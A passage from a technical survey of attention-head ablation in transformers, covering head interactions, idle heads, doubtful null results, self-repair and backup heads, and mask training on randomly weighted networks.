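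The same thing happens within a single layer. For the first encoder layer, the effects of removing heads one at a time predict a change between −0.51 and +0.13 when only one head is kept, depending on which head it is. Keeping the best of the sixteen heads gave a change of −1.31.

The discrepancy for two heads $a$ and $b$ has a standard measure, the interaction. Writing $C(a)$ for the fixed-weight cost of removing $a$ alone and $C(a,b)$ for the cost of removing both,

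$$I(a,b) = C(a,b) - C(a) - C(b).$$

An invented example shows how much this term can obscure. Two heads each signal that the next word should be "John". If at least one signal arrives, the model gives "John" a probability of 0.9, and otherwise 0.1. Removing both heads raises the loss on "John" by $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ nats. The table compares this pair with two other arrangements in which removing both heads produces the same increase.

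| Arrangement | Cost without $a$ | Cost without $b$ | Cost without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable: either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | +2.20 |
| Independent: each triples the probability | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Chain: $b$ needs what $a$ supplies | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | −2.20 |

Removing heads one at a time makes the interchangeable heads look useless and the chained heads look twice as important, in total, as they are. Testing pairs is not always enough either. If three heads are interchangeable and any one is sufficient, removing one or two doesn't affect performance, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Performance drops only when all three are removed. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the groups get larger.

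Two heads can have a positive interaction even if neither reacts to the loss of the other. In the toy network of the first section, head A adds $6x_1$ and head B adds $4x_2$, and neither depends on the other. Removing both raises the squared error by $52 + 48\rho$, compared with 36 and 16 for the single removals, so the interaction is $48\rho$, which comes entirely from squaring the error. If the experimenter measures the change in the output instead, the two effects add exactly and the interaction is zero. A paper that reports an interaction therefore has to specify the quantity it was computed on.

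Measured interactions in language models can be large. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed eleven heads of GPT-2 small that help it complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Removing them together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each alone. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) mapped all 45 pairs among ten heads on the same task and found both substitution and cooperation. Three of the ten had almost no effect when tested alone but contributed in pairs. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) also measured a non-negligible interaction between a head and a feed-forward block in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

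Researchers use "redundancy" both when removing components together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects and when it has a smaller one. Interchangeable components produce a larger joint effect, because little changes until both are removed. A later feature that requires two inputs produces a smaller one, because removing either input disables it and removing the second adds nothing. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed learned features (directions in the residual stream, not heads) from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The joint effect was about 0.74 of the sum for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy and takes it as evidence that the model has no later features that require several inputs at once, but such features would also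 make the joint effect smaller than the sum.

### Telling the explanations apart

At least five explanations fit a removal that changes little, and more than one can be true of the same head.

| Explanation | Measurement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The head is idle | Its output on many kinds of text | Near zero, or constant, throughout |
| It is idle on these inputs | The same removal on other data | A cost appears elsewhere |
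| Other heads already supply the same contribution | Joint removals | The joint cost exceeds the sum, while the other heads' outputs stay the same after the first removal |
| Other components react to its loss | Later components' outputs with and without the head | They change in a way that offsets the loss |
| The metric is blind | A removal that should do harm, and a second metric | The score stays flat although the model got worse |

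Some heads are idle, meaning they produce almost no output. This can happen when a head puts nearly all its attention on the first token and the value vector there is close to zero. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of finding idle heads in 14 models. The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output vectors relative to other heads in its layer, which worked best in 8 of the models. Looking only at attention to the first token missed some idle heads, because a head can spread its attention over several tokens and still produce almost nothing. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, within 1% of the original.

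Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to zero separately for each input, so the 12% isn't a fixed set of useless heads. A head zeroed on one question may have been active on the next. They also cite an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which how much performance dropped after removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for computer code. A null result on a single dataset therefore can't show whether a head is always idle or active only on other kinds of text.

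Michel and colleagues tested whether the same heads matter on different data by repeating the single-head removals on noisier text for translation and on sentence pairs from other sources for BERT. The effects on the old and new data had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one usually mattered on the other. They took this as a sign that the most important heads are "universally" important. The result is weaker evidence about the lowest-ranked heads, because with a correlation of that size, many heads could still matter on only one of the datasets.

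Duplication and reaction are hard to distinguish from idleness. Gong and colleagues prove that a head that acts only when others fail can be identical, in the intact model, to one that never does anything. Both can have the same output, the same slope of the model's output with respect to that output, and no effect when removed alone. In that case, measuring each head more precisely doesn't help, and the experimenter has to remove other heads and measure again. To find out whether the remaining heads were already supplying the contribution or changed their behaviour, the experimenter also has to record their outputs before and after the removal, as the next section discusses.

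### A null result from three kinds of intervention

A metric can pass many checks and still be unable to detect the effect of removing heads. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested whether particular heads in Geneformer encode which genes regulate which. The model has 18 layers of 18 heads and takes a cell's genes as its tokens, ordered by activity. Kendiukhov ranked the 324 heads by how well their attention weights matched a database of known regulatory relations, then removed the highest-ranked ones.

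The score measured how well attention weights predict which other genes change when a laboratory silences one gene, averaged over 280 silenced genes. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The intact model scored 0.704.

| Intervention | Score |
|---|---|
| Zero the 5 best-matching heads | 0.704 |
| Zero the 50 best-matching heads | 0.701 |
| Zero 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Make the 10 best-matching heads attend equally to all genes | 0.703 |
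| Zero all heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |
| Zero the feed-forward blocks in layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |
| Zero the feed-forward block in layer 8 | about 0.699 |

Zeroing heads, flattening their attention, and zeroing feed-forward blocks all gave almost the same null result for the supposedly regulatory parts. Kendiukhov also checked whether the interventions affected the model at all. *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, a post about the same experiments, explains that this check was needed because removing a head whose output was already near zero shows nothing about whether the model relies on it. The check found clear changes in the model's internal vectors, and interventions on the best-matching heads changed its final output 23 times as much as the same interventions on random heads. The null result therefore can't be explained by the heads being idle. Kendiukhov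 concludes that the relevant computation is spread redundantly over the network.

Part of the table may have a simpler explanation, which is that the removal experiments took their score from the attention weights of layer 13. Kendiukhov also gives 0.704 for those weights on the same 280 silenced genes. If the score came from there, removing anything that runs later could not have affected it. The difference was zero to four decimal places only for the components that run later, which are the heads of layer 14 and the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15. Removing the feed-forward block of layer 8, which runs earlier, did lower the score. The check on the final output could not reveal the problem, because the final output also comes after layer 13.

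This explanation would also apply to some of the best-matching heads, since attention in the late layers matched the database best. It can't apply to all of them, because zeroing the top 50 lowered the score slightly, so some must be in layers early enough to affect it. For those heads the null result stands, and it remains a reasonable guess that other heads duplicate their work.

The comparison with random heads is less reliable than it looks in the table. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered the score by 0.007, which Kendiukhov takes to show that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones, but zeroing 50 random heads lowered it by only 0.0002. Perhaps the 20 happened to include an important early head. Kendiukhov concedes that the study lacks a decisive positive control, a case in which the method recovers regulatory knowledge that is known to be there. It would have been easier to check,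 before removing each component, that the score depends on something computed after it, and this would have caught the problem with layer 13.

### Removals in models that reason

A null result is also doubtful when the test uses few questions, as often happens with language models that write out their reasoning, because each answer is long and takes a lot of compute. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed heads from a reasoning model with 1,920 of them and tested it on mathematics problems. It targeted "receiver heads", whose attention converges on a few earlier sentences of the reasoning. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or others. With 256 removed, accuracy was 48.8% when they were receiver heads and 52.7% when they were chosen at random. With 512 removed, it was 28% and 37%, a significant difference.

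The comparison used only 32 problems. With 256 heads removed, the 95% confidence interval for the receiver heads ran from 39.3% to 58.3%, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss of several percentage points. "No significant change" at 128 heads is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one. The result at 512 shows that the heads matter jointly, although by then the model had lost more than a quarter of all its heads.

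Noise can also make removal look beneficial. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* reports that removing single heads often left accuracy unchanged or raised it, in one case by 16% on counting and probability problems. For each of seven school subjects, the plotted gains compare the intact model with the best of a layer's pruned versions. The same 500 questions were used both to pick the best versions and to score them. The best of a dozen noisy scores will usually beat the baseline even if no head makes any difference. The reviewer raised the same objection to the 2019 paper. The gains are probably not all luck, though, because a method that learned from separate training questions which head to remove for a given problem beat random choice on the test questions. If different removals help with different questions, many answers can change while average accuracy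 stays the same.

In the same experiments, three of the four models scored nearly zero after losing one particular head in the first layer. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) similarly found that removing one head cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in another. The paper is right to draw no conclusion from this, since removing one of only three random early-layer heads tested for comparison in the second model lowered accuracy by 45 points, and the authors had not checked whether the model could still write an answer in the required format. The finding does show that the average effect of removing a head predicts little about the effect of removing any particular one.

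*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) has a more convincing null result. It examines cases in which a model writes a plus where a minus belongs, or the reverse. Removing the output of the strongest single head at the position of the sign changed none of 147 wrong signs and moved the model's preference between the signs by only 0.17 in raw output score. Zeroing a whole attention layer in Qwen, one of the models tested, corrected none either. Raw scores can reveal effects too small to flip a sign, and they did shift when the experimenters intervened on feed-forward blocks together. Removing the strongest head had less than 7% of that effect, so the wrong sign does not depend on any one head at that position. Several heads in different layers could still be producing it jointly, and single removals would miss this for the same reason they did in the translation model.

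## Testing whether other heads cover for a removed one

Removing a head can have little effect because later heads and feed-forward blocks change their outputs in a way that partly makes up for the loss. This happens within a single forward pass, without the weight changes through which other components can take over the head's role during retraining. Detecting this compensation requires measuring both how much the head adds to the output directly and how much the output falls when the head is removed.

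### Direct and total effect

The model's last step gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Apart from a constant, the logit of a token $y$ is a sum over components:

$$\ell(y) = \sum_c d_c, \qquad d_c = \frac{\langle o_c, w_y \rangle}{S}$$

Here $d_c$ is the direct contribution of component $c$, $o_c$ is the vector that the component adds to the residual stream at the position of the prediction, and $w_y$ holds the weights the model uses to score token $y$. The final normalisation divides by $S$, which grows with the length of the residual stream vector.

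McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, brought two definitions from causal inference to this setting. For a head whose output the experimenter replaces,

$$\text{total effect} = \ell(\text{head replaced, the rest reacts}) - \ell(\text{intact}),$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \ell(\text{head replaced, the rest held at its intact values}) - \ell(\text{intact}).$$

The total effect is what an ordinary removal measures. The direct effect needs no second run under zero ablation, because it is simply $-d_h$, the head's own contribution with its sign flipped. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

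$$\text{self-repair} = \text{total effect} - \text{direct effect}$$

In one example, a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the network made up 60% of the loss. A result above 0.5 would mean that removing the head raised the logit. For a head with a positive contribution, a negative result means that later components contributed less to the correct token's logit without it.

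This measure works only for heads that directly affect the output. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because later layers use what they supply. A head that records which token came before each token may contribute nothing directly to any logit. The gap between its total and direct effects mostly reflects disruption to later layers, so it is weak evidence of whether another head could record the same information. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation.

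### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known case of other heads covering for a removed one comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56. To find the heads that write the answer, they replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to the logits. Three heads stood out, called "name movers", which attend mainly to the right name and copy it.

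Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with averages lowered the score by only 5%, even though these heads had looked essential. When Wang and colleagues repeated their search with those outputs replaced, they found other heads writing the right name, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the wrong name.

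Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues then found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers removed whole attention layers, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred answer. They compared the direct effect, which holds later layers fixed, with the total effect, which lets later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since a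 removal might also disrupt later steps, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed much more after the removal, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

A second reaction came from late feed-forward blocks. In the intact model these often lowered the logit of the preferred answer, and after the removal they lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two reactions together made up for about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the feed-forward blocks. The experiment could not show which heads were responsible, because it removed a whole layer at a time.

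### Repair without a substitute

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text. They replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, and averaged the effects over a million tokens. Many heads had a smaller total effect than direct effect, because the rest of the network made up for some of the loss, though seldom all of it. The amount restored varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, and might be almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another.

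Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. This was surprising, because the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in this model run side by side, so no head or feed-forward block comes after the last layer's heads. The final normalisation does, however. If $S'$ is its divisor after the removal and nothing else reacts,

$$\text{total effect} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell(y) + \frac{S}{S'} \times \text{direct effect}.$$

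Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, which makes $S/S'$ larger than 1 and scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token in the example above had a logit of 10 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The formula gives $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$. Normalisation alone therefore reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.31, which accounts for 0.19 of the 0.3 in self-repair. Later heads and feed-forward blocks account for the other 0.11.

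The size of this effect depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, on the tokens where it contributed most, $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of tokens when the replacement was an output from other text, 99% when it was the mean output, and 100% when it was zero. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation at its intact value while the head is removed.

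Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% of self-repair to normalisation in their introduction, but they calculate that figure by dividing the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct contribution. It therefore doesn't imply that other components supply the remaining 70%. They use only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributes most, and they cap the ratio for each token between 0 and 100% because uncapped ratios were often extreme. They say the figure could partly mean that, on 30% of tokens, normalisation repairs more than the head contributed.

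Rushing and Nanda give no matching total for the other components, but they show that a few neurons in the last feed-forward block can matter a lot. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful neuron offset at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many of the helpful neurons lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less once the head was removed, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

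"Self-repair" is a misleading name for anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, although nothing has taken over the head's job. The head's net contribution was 0.3, which ordinary removal measured correctly.

### Separating the kinds of repair

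Work from 2026 makes it possible to say how much of the repair is a substitute stepping in. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that copy the right name in the same kind of sentence, and split the result exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$H$ is the fall in the score and $D$ is the direct contribution lost. Copy-suppression heads attend back to a name that the model is about to predict and lower its logit, and $R$ is how much less they lower it after the removal. $B$ is the net change from all other heads and feed-forward blocks, and $N$ is the change due to normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, $R$, $B$ and $N$ together restored 0.97 logits. $R$ was 0.32 and $B$ was 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for $N$.

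They also compared six Pythia models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered the whole loss and ended about 0.05 above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. The small model recovers more partly because its copy-suppression heads have more suppression to release. They subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact model, compared with 0.2 in the largest. A result from GPT-2 small may therefore exaggerate how well a large model covers for its heads. However, these results all concern one task, and repair did not decline steadily with size when Gupta and colleagues zeroed half of all heads at random.

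Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that backups do not switch on at all. They took two of GPT-2 small's name movers and moved their outputs gradually from their normal value (a dose $\lambda$ of 1) to their value on the same sentence with the names exchanged (a dose of −1). A component that switches on should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough, and then rise. For seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers, the contribution to the score instead followed a line:

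$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

The slope was −0.89 for a head already known for copy suppression, and between −0.02 and −0.13 for the five backup name movers among the seven heads. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent backup is the release of a connection already active in the intact model.

The linear fit is a good argument against a sudden switch, although a smooth curve might fit as well. But the negative slope shows only that a head's contribution rises as the name movers' signal weakens, not that the head opposed the right name to begin with. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together already added 0.57 to the score in the intact model, so "released opposition" describes the copy-suppression head better than it describes the backups.

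Ahmad and colleagues also tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on true and false statements, and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's higher figure, because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

### Duplicate or backup

Two heads can be interchangeable because both do the job all the time, or because one starts when the other stops. In an invented example, the model gives the right answer whenever the signals for it add up to at least 2, and head A always supplies 2 when it is on.

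| | B's signal, A on | B's signal, A off | Answer without A | Answer without A and B | Answer without A, B frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a duplicate | 2 | 2 | right | wrong | right |
| B is a backup | 0 | 2 | right | wrong | wrong |

Removing A and B together gives the wrong answer in both rows, so it shows that B can cover for A but not how. To tell whether B is a duplicate or a backup, the experimenter removes A and freezes B's output at its value from the intact run. The answer stays correct if B is a duplicate, because B was already supplying the signal, but becomes wrong if B is a backup, because B can no longer react to A's removal.

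For a real model, the test takes four steps.

1. Run the intact model and save every head's output and direct contribution.
2. Remove the head under study and list the later heads whose direct contributions rise, noting which of them were negative before.
3. On new prompts, remove the head again and hold the listed heads at their outputs from the intact run on the same prompt. Let everything after them run normally.
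4. As a control, freeze the same number of heads that reacted little.

Gupta and colleagues used a similar procedure, choosing the heads on 1,000 prompts and testing on 2,000 others. The table shows how far the score fell, in logits, for their two smallest and two largest models. A negative number means the score rose.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
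| Direct contribution lost | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Fall, all free to react | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Fall, backups frozen | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Fall, backups and copy-suppression heads frozen | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.02 |

In the two small models, freezing the backups made little difference. Most of the damage appeared only when the copy-suppression heads were frozen too, so most of the cover came from those heads pushing less against the correct answer. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the remaining attention heads increased their combined contribution by only 0.07 logits, but freezing the helpful ones caused a loss of 0.30 logits. The combined change can therefore understate how much individual heads compensate. Other heads may have moved the opposite way and cancelled much of the help, but Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested this.

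The backups in GPT-2 small are partly duplicates. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the score fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the score by a further 0.57. This is about half the 1.11 increase in their contribution, presumably because other components adjusted to the freezing in turn. Freezing eight random heads lowered the score by 0.27, with an uncertainty of 0.37, so this control was too noisy to be of much use.

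A head that acts as a backup on particular prompts may also behave differently elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda saw GPT-2's backup name movers moving names on more general text with nothing removed. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names on the original task too. They tentatively suggest that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers, which come earlier, clear the signal after responding. Removing the name movers would then leave the signal in place for the backups.

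Step 2 finds only heads that write to the output directly. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, avoids this limit. It measures the effect of removing each candidate head, both in the intact model and with the main heads already removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, it ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Holding the normalisation fixed raised this to 98%, so rescaling does not explain the result. When other trios of heads were removed instead, with similar damage, the figure was 40%, which is no better than chance.

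The method is less reliable outside this well-studied circuit. Its ranking agreed with the freezing test in eleven of twelve tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It is probably best used to choose candidate heads for the freezing test.

### Compensation as an explanation for small effects

When a removal has less effect than expected, papers often mention compensation without running any of these tests. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs written to manipulate a language model. They scored each head's influence on the verdict and removed the six that mattered most for correctly detected attacks. On 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks, the pruned classifier caught 257 fewer attacks and correctly passed 50 more harmless prompts. Its F1, a score lowered by both missed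 attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.912 to 0.898.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensated, perhaps because the model is larger than the task requires, but they leave testing this to future work. The result fits equally well with the six heads never having contributed much. It also fits a slight shift towards the "harmless" verdict, since false "harmful" verdicts fell and false "harmless" verdicts rose. The influence score Bouger and colleagues use already includes each head's projection onto the verdict, so recomputing the projections with the six heads off would have been an easy first test for compensation.

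*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to distinguish animate from inanimate things, removed them, and repeated the search on what remained. The circuits it found the second time reproduced almost none of the original behaviour, which makes a strong, compact backup unlikely. The search could still have missed a backup spread thinly over many components, and the removed circuit may have been large enough to include its own backups.

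### Whether a covered head has a function

Rushing and Nanda ask how to interpret a head that makes a large direct contribution but whose removal doesn't hurt the model's performance. The head could be irrelevant, or it could be important and the rest of the model could compensate for its removal.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives the case for calling a head important even when other heads cover for its removal. Interpretability research mostly relies on the "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at once. The bottle would have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the test implies that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines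 it generally as any case in which a theory of causality recognises a cause that fails the but-for test.

Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as a related case, preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw is still the cause, and by the same reasoning the name movers produce the right name in the intact model, even though other heads would produce it if the name movers were removed.

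Removing components one at a time can miss a main cause that has a backup, because a perfect backup would hide the effect of the removal. Mueller says that single removals find the main cause and miss the backup, but they find the main cause only to the extent that the backup compensates incompletely. Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expects that causes in a network will usually add up, leaving each with some measurable effect. To catch the exceptions, Mueller recommends removing sets of components, and also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive.

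The opposing view assigns the role to the group of heads rather than to any one head. Wang and colleagues' standard for a complete explanation tends to support this view. They imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. An explanation that covers only one circuit predicts the intact model's behaviour perfectly, but wrongly predicts that the behaviour will disappear when that circuit is removed, so a complete explanation has to include both.

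Induction heads, which find what followed the current token the last time it appeared, provide some of the strongest evidence for the group view. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five clearest induction heads from each of several models and measured how much of its gain on repeated text each model lost. GPT-2-large lost only 3.6%, and the most any model lost was 63.7%. Removing the whole community of heads that the induction heads belong to did far more damage. Pythia-2.8B lost 97.1% of its gain this way, compared with 2.9% when the same number of heads was removed from outside the community.

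But that community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it is hard to justify choosing exactly those heads. A comparison set with the same number of heads in each layer shared only 222 heads with the community, yet removing that set eliminated 90.5% of the gain. A group this large may be necessary for the task even if some of its heads don't contribute.

A toy model by McGrath and colleagues helps to decide between the two views. One component supplies $x$, a later one responds with $f$, and the output is $y = x + f$. In the first version, $f = -x$, so the output is always zero. In the second, $f$ is zero while $x$ is present and replaces $x$ when it is removed, so the output never changes. In both versions, $x$ has the same direct effect, removing it leaves the output unchanged, and removing it with $f$ frozen changes the output. The versions differ in the sign of $f$ in the intact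 model, so step 2 of the procedure records it.

Only the version with a replacement resembles Suzy's rock. The name movers fit it fairly well, since they write the right name in the intact model and the backups write more of it when the name movers are removed. Mueller's view therefore holds for them, and the claim that "the model can do without these heads" is as much about the backups as about the heads removed. The 410-million-parameter Pythia is closer to the version in which $f$ cancels $x$. Its score hardly fell even with the backups frozen, so the removed heads' net contribution was probably already small in the intact model, and other heads had little to take over.

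## Training only the mask while the weights stay fixed

In the experiments so far, a researcher mostly decided which heads to remove and then measured the damage. Mask training reverses the order. The researcher decides how well the network has to do a task, and an optimiser searches for a small set of heads, or of smaller parts, that can do it with everything else switched off. No weight changes, but choosing the mask already fits the network to data, which makes the result harder to interpret than an ordinary removal. (Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, train the weights as well, as Voita and colleagues did, so those results belong with retraining.)

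### How the search works

A mask entry has to end up as 0 or 1, but gradient descent changes values gradually. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) used a standard solution, which is to give each part $i$ of the network a trainable number $\theta_i$ and draw that part's mask value at random from a distribution that depends on $\theta_i$.

1. For each part, draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute
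$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \theta_i}{\beta}\right), \qquad z_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s_i - 0.1)\big).$$
The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply. Stretching $s_i$ slightly beyond that range and cutting off the ends lets $z_i$ be exactly 0 or exactly 1 in many draws.
2. Run the network with each part multiplied by its $z_i$, and compute the loss on the task.
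3. Add a penalty, $\lambda$ times the average probability that a part is on at all. For one part that probability is $\sigma(\theta_i + 2.4\beta)$. Gradient descent then adjusts the $\theta_i$ to lower the total, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer parts on.
4. Set each mask entry to 0 or 1 and test the network again. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, keep a part if its probability of being on is above one half.

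The test in step 4 matters because a mask value of 0.5 halves a head's output, while removing the head eliminates all of it, so a network that performs well with fractional values may do worse after the cut. Cao and colleagues also found it useful to start with no penalty, increase $\lambda$ steadily over the middle half of training, and then hold it constant.

### How choosing parts can build a new function

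Suppose a layer has five heads that multiply the same input $x$ by 0.83, −0.62, 0.29, −0.91 and 0.14, and the layer adds up the results. The full layer outputs $-0.27x$, while keeping only the first three heads gives $0.50x$. If the task is to halve a number, the masked layer does it perfectly, but the full layer gets the sign wrong. The masked result shows that these three heads can halve a number without the other two, not that the full layer halves numbers.

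Five numbers have 32 subsets and twenty have over a million, so with enough random numbers, some subset adds up to almost exactly any modest target. Similarly, a subset of a real network's random weights can perform a task without being trained. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained a small image classifier to find which weights ended up large, then returned those weights to their original random values and set the rest to zero. The resulting network classified nearly 40% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. They argue that "masking is training" because weights that end up small mostly move towards zero during training, so setting them to zero changes the network in the same direction as training would.

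They then optimised the mask directly, and others did the same with larger networks. All weights in the third column are random.

| Network | Task | Random weights, trained mask | Trained weights, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Four-layer convolutional network | Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 73.3% | 78.1% |
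| Small transformer | German to English | 29.45 BLEU | 34.66 BLEU |
| Larger transformer | English to German | 17.29 BLEU | 27.51 BLEU |

The ImageNet result comes from *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019). The masked network kept 30% of its weights and was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34, a smaller standard network. Within each layer, its random weights all had the same size and differed only in sign. With ordinary random weights, accuracy was 68.0%. The translation results come from *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021), which repeated a single random layer with a different mask each time, so the translator's layers differed only in their masks.

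Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results on small photographs when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. They point out that the number of possible subsets is largest when half the weights are kept. Accuracy also rose when they made the network wider but kept the same number of weights. What a mask can learn therefore depends on how many subsets are available, as well as on how many weights are kept. This is a reason for caution about *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which extracts subnetworks from a trained transformer that retain about 50% to 70% of the weights in most layers. A mask that keeps this share of the weights can also get good performance from a random network, so good performance alone is weak evidence of how the full model works.

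### Theorem 3 of Wen and colleagues

The theorem that Wen and colleagues proved extends the five-number example to whole transformers. The target $T$ is any transformer with $L$ layers and two-layer feed-forward blocks in which no weight matrix can lengthen a vector. The starting point is a random transformer with $4L$ layers, four-layer feed-forward blocks, and weights drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. It has to be wider than the target, but the required width grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed and $\delta$ the chance of failure. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, there is a way to zero individual weights of the random transformer so that the result $\tilde T$ satisfies

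$$\|\tilde T(X) - T(X)\| \le \varepsilon \|X\|$$

for every input $X$ of a given number of token vectors, each of length at most 1. The norm is the length of the longest token vector. Wen and colleagues also let the pruning bypass the normalisation in a layer, since normalisation is hard to undo.

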